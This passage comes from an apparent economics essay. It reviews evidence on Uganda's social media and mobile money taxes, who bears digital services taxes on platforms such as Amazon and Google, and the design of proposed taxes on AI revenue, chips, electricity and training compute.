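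In January 2020, Akol called for a levy on internet data instead. The government introduced one in July 2021, at 12% of the price of data before value added tax, and dropped the social media tax. The government can measure data use, and users can't avoid the levy with a VPN, because VPN traffic uses data too. But the levy also applies to people who go online only to study or work, so it hardly targets the gossip that the government wanted to discourage.

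### How many people stopped using the internet

The best-known claim about the tax is that it drove five million Ugandans off the internet in three months. Nanfuka, in *Social Media Tax Cuts Ugandan Internet Users by Five Million*, reports that internet users fell from 47.4% of the population (18.5 million people) in June 2018 to 35% in September. Other outlets reported smaller losses, with IT News Africa (2019) giving a fall from 16 million to 13.5 million and 256 Business News a fall of 3 million. Freedom House, a US group that tracks political rights, also attributed the decline to the tax.

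The regulator's own figures, however, show a rise in mobile internet subscriptions. UCC (2019), a market report from the Uganda Communications Commission, puts them at 9.9 million in the quarter before the tax and 13.6 million in the quarter after it. They reached 14.4 million by the end of the year.

The claim of five million probably comes from comparing users with subscriptions, which are fewer because several people can share one. The 35% for September matches the 13.6 million subscriptions divided by the population, whereas the 47.4% for June is supposed to be users divided by the population. Comparing users in both quarters, the UCC report shows an estimated rise from 14.9 million to 20.4 million. That estimate isn't independent evidence, because it is about 1.5 times the number of subscriptions in each quarter.

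Concluding that the tax did no harm would be just as wrong. A 38% rise in subscriptions in a single quarter is suspiciously large and may reflect a change in how phone companies counted them. *2019 After Access The State of ICT in Uganda* (2019) cites early evidence that data use and phone companies' revenue fell significantly between the start of the tax and November 2018. Even a perfect count would not isolate the effect of the tax, because internet use in Uganda would have changed anyway.

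Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld addressed this problem with a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other countries that stands in for Uganda without the tax. They collected location-tagged tweets from across sub-Saharan Africa and counted active users every ten days. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed Uganda's numbers before July 2018. Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda received the largest weights. Their estimate of the tax's effect is the gap that opened between Uganda and this average afterwards. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the exercise for countries that had no such tax.

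The researchers found that the tax reduced the number of active Twitter users by about 13%. The number fell by 18% among people who tweeted less than once a day and by 17% among people without an Apple device, which they used as a rough sign of lower income. The number of new accounts fell by 20%.

A 13% loss of users is far too small to explain an 83% revenue shortfall. Twitter users who share their location are probably richer than the average Ugandan on WhatsApp, so the tax may have driven away a larger share of other users. But the payment figures also suggest that the loss of users doesn't explain the shortfall, since far more people paid at least once than the target required.

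If the purpose was to discourage dissent, the tax seems to have backfired. Tweets about protests and other collective action rose by 31% relative to the synthetic control, and recorded protests and riots rose by 47%. Many people were protesting against the tax itself. In the first ten days of the tax, more than 30% of the tweets about collective action contained the word "tax", compared with less than 5% normally.

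Another possible reason, according to Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld, is that the tax changed who used Twitter. Long-standing users and those with Apple devices were more likely to stay, and they were already more likely to tweet about protests before the tax. Driving away casual users would therefore have left a higher proportion of activists. The researchers can't tell which explanation matters more, or rule out that something else caused the unrest. One obvious candidate is the tax on mobile money that Uganda introduced the same day.

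### Taxes on mobile money

*Mobile money* lets people store and send money by phone without a bank account. It works on even basic phones, and users deposit and withdraw cash through local agents. Kenya began taxing it in 2013, and at least fifteen countries in sub-Saharan Africa had done so by 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund working paper *Taxing Mobile Money* (Barczay, Hebous and colleagues, 2025).

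These taxes are much harder to evade than a charge for visiting Facebook, because the operator that collects the tax also makes the transfer. People can avoid the tax only by moving money some other way. Uganda's version raised 105 billion shillings in its first six months, about twice its target, according to 256 Business News. A higher initial rate probably accounts for part of the surplus.

Barczay and colleagues built a model of that choice. Suppose that sending 10,000 francs costs 100 francs by mobile money, 120 through a bank and 300 in cash, counting the bus fare and the risk of theft. A 40-franc tax raises the mobile money cost to 140. A sender with a bank account switches to the bank and is 20 francs worse off. A sender without one sticks with mobile money and is 40 francs worse off. The government collects 40 francs from the second sender and nothing from the first, whose 20-franc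 loss is an excess burden, meaning a loss to users that brings in no revenue.

They tested the model with data from a large mobile operator, covering about a fifth of its users in each of three countries. Cameroon introduced a 0.2% tax on transfers and withdrawals in January 2022, and the Central African Republic introduced one of 1% in April 2024. Mali had no such tax during either period. The researchers paired each taxed user with a user in Mali of similar age, sex, location and previous spending, and followed both from six months before the tax to six months after it. For Cameroon, they used only Muslim-majority regions, because the tax took effect just after Christmas and a seasonal drop in spending might have looked like a response to it.

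Relative to Mali, the monthly value of taxed transactions fell by 40% in Cameroon and 47% in the Central African Republic, and their number fell by 33% and 51%. When the researchers instead compared taxed with untaxed transactions within each country, the fall in value was similar (about 40% and 36%), but the fall in number was only about 10% and 8.5%. We can therefore be more confident about the size of the fall in value than about the size of the fall in number.

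A tax of 0.2% had such a large effect because the service was already cheap. For a transfer of between 50,001 and 80,000 francs in Cameroon, the operator charged 100 francs and the tax added another 100 to 160. On average, the tax raised the price of a taxable transaction by 19%. Barczay and colleagues divide the 40% fall by this increase and conclude that a 10% rise in price reduces the value of transactions by about 21%. That may overstate people's sensitivity to price, because large transfers make up much of the value and their price rose by far more than the average, in some cases by 400%.

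### Who kept paying

When mobile money was taxed, people with bank accounts reduced their use the most. In surveys from across Africa, the taxes lowered the share of people who had used mobile money in the past year by about 8 percentage points, from around 22%. Among people with bank accounts, the share fell by about 20 points. The poorest households barely changed their behaviour. In Cameroon, the value of taxed transactions fell by 27% in the regions with the most bank accounts and by 21% in those with the fewest.

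As a result, the burden was heaviest where people had the fewest alternatives. In the Cameroonian regions with the fewest bank accounts, the tax took 0.37% of household spending, compared with 0.16% in the regions with the most. Switching explains only a little of this gap, because the figures would have been 0.47% and 0.22% if nobody had changed their behaviour. The gap arose mainly because people in the poorer regions sent almost as much money by phone as people in the richer ones, although their households spent less than half as much overall.

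Barczay and colleagues estimate that the excess burden was about a third of the revenue. The abstract gives 35% and the introduction 33%, but the method is too rough for the difference to matter. They multiply the tax rate by the full value of the lost transactions, as if everyone who switched had lost the full amount of the tax. In their own model, people who switch lose less than that, or they would have stayed and paid. But they also divide the loss by official revenue, which is almost twice what their sample implies, and this lowers the estimate. If people who switched lost half the tax on average, and we use the revenue implied by the sample, the result is again about a third.

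### What people used instead

Uganda first taxed mobile money deposits, transfers and withdrawals at 1%. After protests, the government cut the rate to 0.5% and taxed only withdrawals. *The consequences of Uganda's mobile money tax* (Spadavecchia, Mugume and colleagues, 2025) reports that users withdrew more than $40 million from their accounts in the first quarter of the tax. According to the Uganda Communications Commission (UCC), balances fell by 42%.

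*The Hidden Costs of Taxing Digital Transactions* (Spadavecchia, 2026) examines the transaction data in more detail. It covers more than 50 million transactions from one of the country's main operators in 2018 and compares districts with many cash machines to districts with few. After the tax, the amounts people sent, received, deposited and withdrew fell by 4% to 12% more where cash machines were common. In those districts, people also deposited more with bank agents, and the central bank issued about 30% more cash to banks than elsewhere. These figures measure the difference between the two kinds of district, so the total national effect could be much larger.

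The money that the tax on phone transfers moved into banks did little for people who had never had an account, and the tax made it harder for some people to borrow. Spadavecchia and colleagues found that customers often withdrew the new deposits quickly, so banks couldn't safely use them for long-term loans. Banks lent more to customers with good credit histories and less to first-time borrowers, and they raised interest rates for people without bank accounts.

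Uganda's transaction records and the IMF's both end within six months of the tax. Ghana's 2022 electronic transfer levy suggests that some of the damage may be temporary. Carreras, Diouf and Niesten found in *The Ghana E-Levy* (2024) that mobile money use fell at first, but that the long-term effect was positive, especially for payments to formal merchants. The levy exempted those payments, so some of the growth may have come from people avoiding the tax. Abounabhan and Diouf note that use returned to its previous level as the government cut the rate, which means that Ghanaians never got used to the original tax.

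Ghana's recovery may also be an exception. Across the African countries that Barczay and colleagues studied, the number of active accounts was about 20% lower in the second year of a tax than it would have been without one, and the effect lasted into the third. Even with the recovery, Ghana's levy raised far less than the government had projected, and the country repealed it in 2025.

### Whether the price explains the fall

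In July 2021, Tanzania introduced a levy of between 10 and 10,000 shillings on each mobile money transfer and withdrawal. The value of transfers between people fell by about 60% within two months. Spadavecchia argues that the extra cost can't explain a fall that large and that the levy also damaged people's trust in mobile money.

The argument relies on a comparison with Uganda, where mobile operators raised their fees in 2012, 2013 and 2014 and customers' balances kept growing. Spadavecchia considers the 2018 tax about as large as those increases, but balances dropped at once. Operators had changed their prices quietly, whereas the tax led to debates in parliament, street protests and a surge in Google searches. Economists call this visibility *salience*. People respond more strongly to a charge they notice, particularly if they take it as a sign of worse to come.

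That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Spadavecchia reports that operators' fees rose by 1% or 2% a year. If that means 1% or 2% of the existing fee, the increase was tiny compared with a 1% tax on the whole amount sent. In Cameroon, a tax of only 0.2% raised prices by 19%. Mobile money was also spreading rapidly in the early 2010s, which could have hidden the loss of some customers.

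The direct evidence on trust is no stronger. The share of Tanzanians who agreed that paying by phone was safer than carrying cash fell from 54% in 2017 to 47% in 2023, but that period also included the pandemic and other upheavals. Spadavecchia used a second Tanzanian survey to compare urban and rural users before and after the levy. Use fell slightly more in cities, but the difference was not statistically significant. Spadavecchia acknowledges that the data can't separate the effects of price, trust and problems among the agents who handle cash.

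Use in Uganda did not recover during 2018, even after the government halved the tax and limited it to withdrawals. This is the best sign that something besides price affected use. People may have lost trust in the service, or they may have already gone to the trouble of finding an alternative and seen no reason to go back.

### Lessons for charges on AI users

The most useful lesson for AI is that a tax could push some people to substitutes that are harder to monitor. Someone who doesn't want to pay a tax on a commercial AI service may be able to download a free model and run it on their own computer, which would be easiest for people with technical skill. This matters for safety because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous user, whereas nobody can do that for a copy on a private machine. Barczay and colleagues have a similar worry about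 people returning to cash, because mobile money leaves records that help governments enforce other taxes and cash does not.

Uganda's experience also suggests that a charge on each use is a poor way to target harmful use, because it drives away the people who value a service least, and they aren't necessarily the ones causing harm. The people who left Twitter were occasional users, while the activists the government wanted to silence mostly stayed. A tax on AI might discourage a student playing with a chatbot but would hardly bother a fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars with the same tool.

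How much people notice a tax on AI use would depend on how a government designed it. A tax they don't notice is better for raising revenue but worse for changing behaviour. Ugandans had to make a separate payment before they could open WhatsApp, but most people with a flat monthly AI subscription wouldn't notice a tax on tokens, because their bill doesn't depend on how many tokens they use. The tax might raise the subscription price and cause some of them to cancel, but it wouldn't give the rest any reason to use the model less.

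Businesses are likely to respond differently from the people in these studies. A company that pays by the token sees the cost on every bill, but it compares that cost with what the work is worth. If $5 of tokens saves $100 of staff time, a 10% tax raises the cost to $5.50 and the company keeps buying them. Companies with thinner margins would cut back, and large buyers could switch to another supplier, but a 40% drop in response to a small tax seems unlikely.

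Network effects may also have made responses to the African taxes larger. People join WhatsApp and mobile money partly because their friends and relatives use them, so each person who leaves gives others less reason to stay. A language model, by contrast, is just as useful to someone whose friends don't use it.

The biggest difference is income. A 10% tax on a $20-a-month AI subscription would cost the subscriber $24 a year if the company passed it on in full. By the 2017 figures that Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld use, that is about 0.04% of GDP per person in the United States, a far smaller share than Uganda's social media tax took there. But AI companies sell worldwide, and some might respond to a tax at home by raising prices everywhere. In Uganda, the same $24 would be about 1.3% of GDP per person, more than the social media tax cost someone who paid it every day.

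## Who ends up paying a digital levy

Uganda charged people directly for using social media. Most proposals for AI would charge the company instead, as a digital services tax does, but the company may pass the charge on to its customers. Several European countries began taxing the revenue of the largest online platforms in about 2020, so researchers can now compare what the platforms charged before and after.

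### Who can walk away

In a competitive market, the side that can more easily do without the deal pays less of the tax. Economists measure this with *elasticity*, the percentage by which the quantity bought or sold changes when the price changes by 1%. For a small tax, the share that ends up in the price is:

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Both elasticities are written as positive numbers. Suppose many companies rent out chips at $10 an hour. When the price rises by 1%, customers rent 1% fewer hours and the companies offer 3% more. The pass-through is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, so a tax of $1 an hour raises the price to $10.75 and leaves the companies with $9.75. Customers pay 7.5% more per hour and rent 7.5% fewer hours. The companies receive 2.5% less per hour and offer 7.5% fewer hours, so supply still equals demand. If customers had a good alternative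 and their demand elasticity were 9, the pass-through would fall to 25%.

The result is the same whether the law requires the companies or their customers to pay the levy. If customers had to send the $1 levy to the government themselves, they would pay the companies $9.75 and still spend $10.75 in total.

### When one company sets the price

Many digital markets have one dominant company, which changes the calculation. Suppose a company without rivals sells a service that costs it $36 per customer. At a price of $50 it would have 50 customers, and it would lose one customer for each dollar it added to the price. Its profit is highest at $68, with 32 customers.

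Now the government takes 10% of the company's revenue. The company keeps only $36 of every $40 it charges, so it sets its price as if each customer cost $40 to serve. The most profitable price rises by $2, to $70. The tax is $7 per customer, so the pass-through is 29%.

With strong competition, customers would pay the whole tax. Rivals would already have pushed the price down to the $36 it costs to serve a customer, so every company would have to charge $40 to break even after the tax. The company without rivals would bear the whole tax itself if an extra customer cost nothing to serve. It would charge $50 with or without the tax, because the price that brings in the most revenue also leaves the most after the government takes a tenth, and it would lose $5 per customer to the tax.

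The 29% figure depends on demand falling in a straight line as the price rises. With other demand curves, a monopolist may pass on much more, sometimes more than the full tax.

Predicting who pays is even harder when a platform has two groups of customers. On Amazon's marketplace, sellers pay a commission and some shoppers pay for a Prime membership. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) discusses a 2010 model in which a tax on one group's payments makes the other group more profitable by comparison. A tax on commissions might therefore lead Amazon to cut them, because attracting more sellers would widen the choice of goods and help it sell more memberships. The paper found no sign that Amazon shifted the tax to Prime. Amazon changed its membership fees only once in the years studied, in August 2022, when it changed them in all five countries at once, including Germany,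 which had no such tax.

Later theory does not settle who ends up paying. Langenmayr and Muddasani cite a model in which a digital services tax makes platforms compete harder with ordinary shops and lowers prices. In a 2026 International Monetary Fund working paper, *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues cite a related model in which the tax weakens competition and leaves consumers worse off.

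### Britain's tax on platforms

The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) describes a 2% tax, in force since April 2020, on the revenue that search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users. A group of companies owes the tax only if these services earn more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million in Britain. A marketplace is taxed only on its own cut of each sale. If a shop sells a £100 watch through Amazon and pays £15 in commission, the tax is 30p.

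A tax on revenue takes a larger share of profit from companies with lower margins. At 2%, it takes a twentieth of the profit of a company with a 40% operating margin and the entire profit of one with a 2% margin. Services with margins below 2.5% can therefore choose a calculation that reflects their margin. Marketplaces also pay half the tax on a transaction if the other party is normally in a country with a similar tax. Most companies can deduct the tax from the profits on which they owe corporation tax.

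The UK's digital services tax raised £380 million in 2021–22, almost 40% more than the government had forecast. Receipts then rose each year, to £576 million, £678 million, £808 million and, in 2025–26, £944 million, according to *UK Collected £944M From Digital Services Tax In Past Year* (Pinner, 2026). The tax rate stayed the same throughout, so receipts grew because the platforms' revenue did.

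Very few companies pay the UK's digital services tax. Hebous and colleagues note that 18 paid in the first year, and that five of them paid about 90% of the total. Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026) counts 28 payers in 2024–25 and 32 in 2025–26. The thresholds are fixed sums of money, so growth and inflation probably pushed some of the newcomers over them.

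None of these figures shows who is poorer because of the tax. The UK government acknowledges that some platforms raised their prices to recover part of the cost, but its report does not estimate how much.

### What Amazon charged its sellers

Langenmayr and Muddasani tried to measure this with the fees Amazon charges other companies to store, pack and deliver their goods, a service called Fulfilment by Amazon. They collected the 14 price lists that Amazon published for Europe between December 2017 and February 2022. For each country, the lists gave 180 fees for parcels of different kinds, sizes and weights. Britain, France, Italy and Spain all introduced a digital services tax in those years. The researchers compared the change in fees in each of these countries with the change in countries that had no tax yet, including Germany, which never adopted one.

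Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026), in the new version of *Navigating the Amazon*, report that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the full amount of the tax. Their 2025 draft had put the average increase at about half the tax, and *The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* (2026) repeated that earlier figure in November.

The tables in the 2025 draft already point that way. The figure of half came from a calculation that pooled all the countries and gave more weight to the fees that came up most often in Amazon's product listings. In that calculation, each percentage point of tax raised fees by 0.5%. Without the weights, the increase was 1%, which is full pass-through. The pooled calculation also compared countries that adopted the tax late with countries where fees had already gone up, which can make the effect look smaller. When the researchers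 estimated each country separately, only Italy fell well short of the full tax:

| Country | Tax rate | Rise in Amazon's fees | Rise in shoppers' prices | Price rise for each €1 or £1 of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| UK | 2% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Italy | 3% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.2 to 1.1 |

The timing in Spain also fits. Amazon's fees there didn't change for six months after the tax began, then rose by about the full amount of the tax as soon as Amazon published its next price list. By September 2021, Amazon mentioned an extra charge for the British and French taxes in its price lists, but it never mentioned the Italian or Spanish taxes there.

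The tax alone cannot explain Britain's figure, because Amazon did not need to raise its fees by 6.8% to recover a 2% tax. The tax also began just as the pandemic was disrupting deliveries. The Italian estimate is so imprecise that the true rise could have been zero or the full 3%. The study covers many thousands of fees, but they reflect one company's decisions about four taxes, and the only comparison is a single country that never had such a tax.

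It is also unclear whether the French tax covers these fees. Langenmayr and Muddasani treat them as taxed, but VATupdate's *French court rules Amazon Prime exempt from digital services tax* (2025) reports that French judges put Fulfilment by Amazon outside the tax. Amazon still adds 3% to these fees for sales in its French store, according to its notice to sellers about 2026 fees. If the ruling stands, sellers are paying a surcharge on a service that the tax doesn't cover.

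Amazon responded to digital services taxes by raising the commissions it charges sellers. In October 2019, three months after France passed its tax, Amazon raised its usual commission there from 15% to 15.45%, a 3% increase (Asen and Bunn, *Amazon Passes France's Digital Services Tax on to Vendors*). It made the same change in Canada in October 2024 (Reevely 2025, *Who pays the DST when you buy on Amazon Marketplace?*). Canada had backdated its tax to 2022, so Amazon was bearing the cost of almost three earlier years itself, but it was also collecting the new fee months before it owed the government anything. Canada had abandoned the tax by July 2025 (Bunn 2025, *Digital Services Taxes State of Play*).

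### What shoppers paid

Sellers can raise their own prices in turn. To find out whether they did, Langenmayr and Muddasani used millions of monthly prices from Keepa, which tracks products on Amazon. Many products are available both from an independent seller, who pays Amazon's fees, and from Amazon itself, which owes no digital services tax on its own sales. The researchers compared the two prices for the same product in the year before and the year after each tax began.

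The independent sellers' prices rose relative to Amazon's in all four countries. Assuming a 15% commission, Langenmayr and Muddasani calculated that the tax on a typical item in France was about 23 cents, but the price before value added tax rose by 25 to 53 cents. They suggest that sellers may have rounded up to prices ending in 49 or 99, or that Amazon may have raised other fees that the researchers could not observe.

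There are reasons to doubt that shoppers paid more than the whole tax. For France, the researchers treated the months before December 2020, when the government started collecting the tax, as the period without it. But Amazon had announced its higher commission for October 2019, so sellers may have adjusted their prices before the comparison began. Laws in France and Spain also limit discounts on new books, so the researchers expected book prices not to change. Book prices did not rise, but the estimates for France imply that independent sellers' book prices fell by almost 4% relative to Amazon's. The tax can't explain that fall, so something else probably affected these prices too.

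Other evidence puts more of the burden on sellers. *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021) studied two Amazon fee increases that affected only some products and found that sellers passed on about 45% of the increase to consumers. One likely reason for the lower figure is competition from products whose fees hadn't changed. A digital services tax raises costs for all independent sellers on a platform at once, so each loses fewer customers by charging more.

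Even then, some sellers absorb the cost. Peter Moon, whose company Herba Health sells supplements in Canada, told Reevely that he hadn't raised his prices and that the money spent on the fee would have paid for another employee. The other marketplaces he used hadn't added a charge, but he made so many of his sales through Amazon that he could hardly leave.

Before the French tax took effect, an economic impact assessment predicted that consumers would bear about 55% of it, sellers 40% and the platforms only 5%. Asen and Bunn quoted that forecast to argue that the tax would miss its target, and people still cite it as though it were a measurement. The Amazon studies are broadly consistent with the forecast's small share for the platform, but their findings differ on how sellers and shoppers split the rest.

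### Surcharges on advertising

Google adds the tax to its advertisers' bills as a separate item. It began charging 2% in Britain in November 2020, seven months after the tax started, according to *Digital Services Taxes and Their Incidence*. Hebous and colleagues list surcharges of 5% in Austria, 3% in Spain, 2.5% in Italy and 2% in France. The French and Italian surcharges will rise to 3% in January 2027, matching those countries' tax rates, according to *Google Ads Surcharges Rise To 3% In France And Italy* (Jarboe, 2026).

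Meta, the owner of Facebook, waited much longer. It announced charges for advertisers in Austria, Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Turkey from July 2026 (Gontarek 2026, *Meta przerzuca podatek cyfrowy na reklamodawców*), when the British tax was six years old. Until then, Meta may have borne the cost itself or recovered some of it through ordinary ad prices.

A surcharge is weaker evidence than it seems that advertisers bear the tax, because they bid against each other for much of Google's ad space. Suppose every advertiser has a fixed budget of £1,020 and spends all of it on ads before the surcharge. With a 2% surcharge, each spends £1,000 on ads and £20 on the fee, so they bid less and the price of an ad falls by about 2%. Google receives £1,020 from each advertiser either way and pays the tax out of it. Advertisers bear the tax only if they keep their bids up despite the surcharge, and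 the published rates don't show whether they do.

Companies may also have political reasons for their prices. Econofact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) points out that a platform might hold its prices down at first to win goodwill, or raise them conspicuously to turn voters against the tax. Either would make early evidence about who pays the tax misleading.

Pass-through can also grow over time as companies find less obvious ways to charge. *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024) looks at a 5% tax on online sports betting. The share that bookmakers passed on to customers rose to about 70% over the first year, then settled at around 80%. The increase coincided with new ways of charging that made the tax harder to notice.

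### The case that platforms bear the tax

Supporters of digital services taxes argue that platforms earn *rent*, or income beyond what a company needs to make an activity worthwhile. Some of that rent is tied to a place. Facebook can earn money from British users' attention only by serving British users, so it can't escape a British tax by moving that business to Ireland. The economists Cui and Hashimzade have defended the digital services tax as a tax on this *location-specific rent*.

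Econofact illustrates the idea with $3 billion of British advertising revenue, of which a 2% tax would take $60 million. If Facebook's software already exists and costs nothing extra to run in Britain, Facebook has no reason to change its prices, because they already bring in the most revenue. It would also stay in Britain, because it would still keep $2.94 billion.

The Amazon evidence does not refute this argument as it applies to advertising. Storing and delivering a parcel takes warehouse space, workers and fuel, so theory predicts that Amazon will raise its fees for these services when the government taxes them. Commissions are a closer test because an extra sale costs the marketplace itself very little. Amazon raised its commissions by the full amount of the tax in France and Canada, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the rent argument. Perhaps it had been charging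 less than it could, either to attract sellers or to avoid regulation, and the tax gave it an excuse to charge more.

There is also some evidence from advertising. Langenmayr and Muddasani cite a 2025 study by Lassmann and colleagues that used Facebook data to find that companies pass corporate taxes on to advertisers. Hebous and colleagues found that after countries adopted digital services taxes, they imported fewer digital services, relative to other services, than countries that did not. That suggests users faced higher prices, although the researchers caution that it doesn't cleanly identify who bore the tax. Their measure of digital services also matches the tax poorly, because it covers telecoms, computer and information services, while most digital services taxes apply to advertising and marketplace fees.

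The UK government sees no sign that its 2% tax has seriously harmed the market. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of people using social media rose from 88% to 96%, and the share using online marketplaces rose from 81% to 90%. Spending on online advertising grew from £23.5 billion in 2021 to more than £35 billion in 2024. The government rightly concedes that this growth isn't conclusive. The pandemic pushed people online, and the tax could have slowed growth a little without anyone noticing. Steady use also wouldn't mean that the platforms bore the tax, because under the pass-through formula, users bear most of the burden if they barely cut back when prices rise.

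### Passing a tax on to AI customers

The IMF researchers note in passing that taxes on AI raise the same question of who really pays. The answer is likely to differ between developers, and even between customers of the same developer.

For example, a start-up might sell a contract-checking tool for $100 a month and spend $60 of that on a developer's language model and $30 on everything else. If its engineers have spent a year tuning the product to that model, and the few other models that are good enough would need months of testing, the start-up can't easily switch. The developer can therefore add a 3% revenue tax to the start-up's bill with little risk of losing its business. The model would then cost $61.80, and the start-up's profit would fall from $10 to $8.20 unless it raised its own price.

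A threshold would not protect this start-up, which might be far too small to owe the tax and still lose 18% of its profit to it, much as Herba Health paid for a tax aimed at Amazon. If the start-up grew past the threshold, it would owe another $3 on its own $100 of revenue, with no credit for the tax already included in what it pays for AI models. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank that opposes digital services taxes, calls this pyramiding. Pyramiding is heaviest when a product passes through many companies before reaching the user, as AI products often do. A credit for tax paid earlier in the chain, like the one in value added tax, would prevent it.

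A developer with cheap rivals has less room to raise its prices. Dozens of models can sort emails well, for example. If the tax covers them all, their prices can rise together and customers will bear much of it. If the cheap ones fall below the tax threshold, or customers can run them on their own machines, the taxed developer has to absorb most of the cost or lose customers. Amazon may have faced this pressure in Italy, where it had less than 18% of the market. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that it kept its fees down there to hold on to sellers. But it passed on the full tax in Spain, where its share was only about 22%, so market share can't be the whole explanation.

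The rent argument is weaker for AI than for social media. Showing one more person an advert costs Facebook almost nothing, but every answer from a language model uses chips and electricity. A revenue tax raises a developer's price more when the cost of running the model makes up more of that price. Training costs don't have this effect, because the developer has already spent the money and another answer doesn't add to it. A developer that has a much better model than anyone else and sells it for far more than it costs to run could therefore bear a good part of the tax, at least until it decides how much to spend on training the next one.

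Companies that lose money would owe a revenue tax too, unless the law includes something like the British relief for low margins. A developer that can't pass the tax on has to take the money from its investors or its budgets. It might train a smaller model next time or cut the team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

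## Taxes on computing power and AI output

A revenue tax depends on prices, which companies can rearrange, so some legislators and economists would rather tax something countable, such as chips, electricity, arithmetic operations or tokens. Companies already measure most of these for billing, but taxing each one discourages a different activity, and some of those activities have little to do with severe harm.

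| Tax base | Who measures it | What the tax discourages | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sellers and customs officials | Buying new processors | Loosely, because chips show only who could train a powerful model |
| Data-centre electricity | Utilities | Using power, particularly in the taxed area | Hardly at all |
| Training operations | Developers, or the cloud companies they rent from | Large training runs | Best of the five, until training methods improve |
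| All compute | Data centre operators | Research and customer service alike | Loosely |
| Tokens sold | Developers' billing systems | Paid use, especially use of little value | Poorly, because it misses whatever happens before a sale |

### Chips and electricity

A tax on chips is easy to collect because few companies make the most advanced ones. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the price of an Nvidia H100, a chip many AI companies have used, at $30,000, so a 25% tax would add $7,500. Once the buyer has paid the tax, each hour of use costs no more than it would have without it, so the tax gives the buyer no reason to leave the chip idle or use it for safer work. The tax also misses chips that companies already own.

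An electricity tax applies for as long as the chips run. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. Utilities add the tax to the operator's bill as a separate line. Operators that generate their own power owe it too, and report their use to a state agency every quarter. If several companies share a data centre, the one that pays the electricity bill is liable. An AI developer that rents space there pays only if its landlord passes the tax on.

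Virginia can keep at most $600 million a year, which is the tax on about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If data centres used 60 billion, the state would collect $660 million and later refund about $60 million, minus its administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator had paid. The effective rate would fall to about 1 cent. A single operator could still lower its bill by using less power, but growth above the cap would not increase the industry's total tax.

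Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data centre equipment (Wingfield, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). The exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). That is more than three times the most the state can collect through the new tax.

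The rate is also tiny compared with the value of the work. Bornstein and Bedi cite estimates of up to 0.34 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, which would have used 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day at 0.34 watt-hours each. Virginia's tax on that electricity would have been $9,350 a day, or $3.4 million a year. Models that reason at length use more power, but the tax would still have to be much higher to change many decisions about AI.

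An electricity tax makes sense for addressing strained power grids or pollution. Bornstein and Bedi mention a 2024 proposal for 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost five times Virginia's rate, but object that it would penalise data centres that run on clean energy. An electricity tax makes much less sense as a safety measure, because the tax per kilowatt-hour is the same whether the electricity is used to train a model that can design a pathogen or to store photos.

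### Training runs

The number of operations in a training run is a better guide to danger, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*, a paper that favours taxing tokens, that the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both used training compute as a proxy for risk. The largest runs are approaching 10²⁷ operations, according to Bornstein and Bedi. A charge of $1 per quintillion operations would add $1 billion to the cost of a run that size and $1,000 to that of a run a million times smaller.

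Developers keep records of their training runs, and if they rent their chips, the cloud company can check those records. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But the boundary between the two is less clear than it used to be. In much of modern training, a model attempts thousands of tasks and learns from its scores, so the chips spend a lot of their time generating tokens, just as they do for customers. A tax on training alone would give developers a reason to classify as much of this work as possible as ordinary use.

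Gordon and Patel point out that a tax on training compute discourages the training that makes models better, and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Discouraging training is a drawback if the aim is economic growth, but it may be the purpose of a tax meant to slow dangerous research. The shrinking base is a problem either way, because a developer that needs fewer operations owes less tax on an equally dangerous model.

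The tax would also encourage developers to look for more efficient methods. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US export controls did this in China, where a shortage of advanced chips pushed the developer DeepSeek to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. They consider this a success, and it was for energy use, but cheaper training also lets more people build dangerous models.

### All compute

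Taxing all compute at the same rate removes the reason to relabel training, but most computing doesn't create new capabilities. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering ChatGPT's users for a year took around 10²⁷ operations, about as many as the largest training runs. A tax on every operation would therefore charge about as much for a year of ChatGPT's answers as for training a new frontier model.

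Senator Wyden's proposal comes closest to a tax on all compute, although it is based on revenue. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests a tax of a few per cent on the gross receipts of data centre operators in the United States. The tax would exempt internet infrastructure, most small local operators and small corporate IT departments. The proposal would also end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the immediate deduction of the full cost of equipment.

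An ordinary receipts tax would miss a company that trains models in its own data centre, because nobody pays it for the work. Wyden's staff would fill that gap with a minimum based on costs. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion a year to run, including a share of what the company spent on the building and chips. With a profit markup of 20%, its *deemed receipts* would be $1.2 billion, and a 3% tax would come to $36 million whether the chips served customers or trained a new model. The minimum would apply to operators with more than, say, $25 billion of data centre assets. It would also apply to any data centre that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. Customers that large probably include the leading AI developers that rent their chips.

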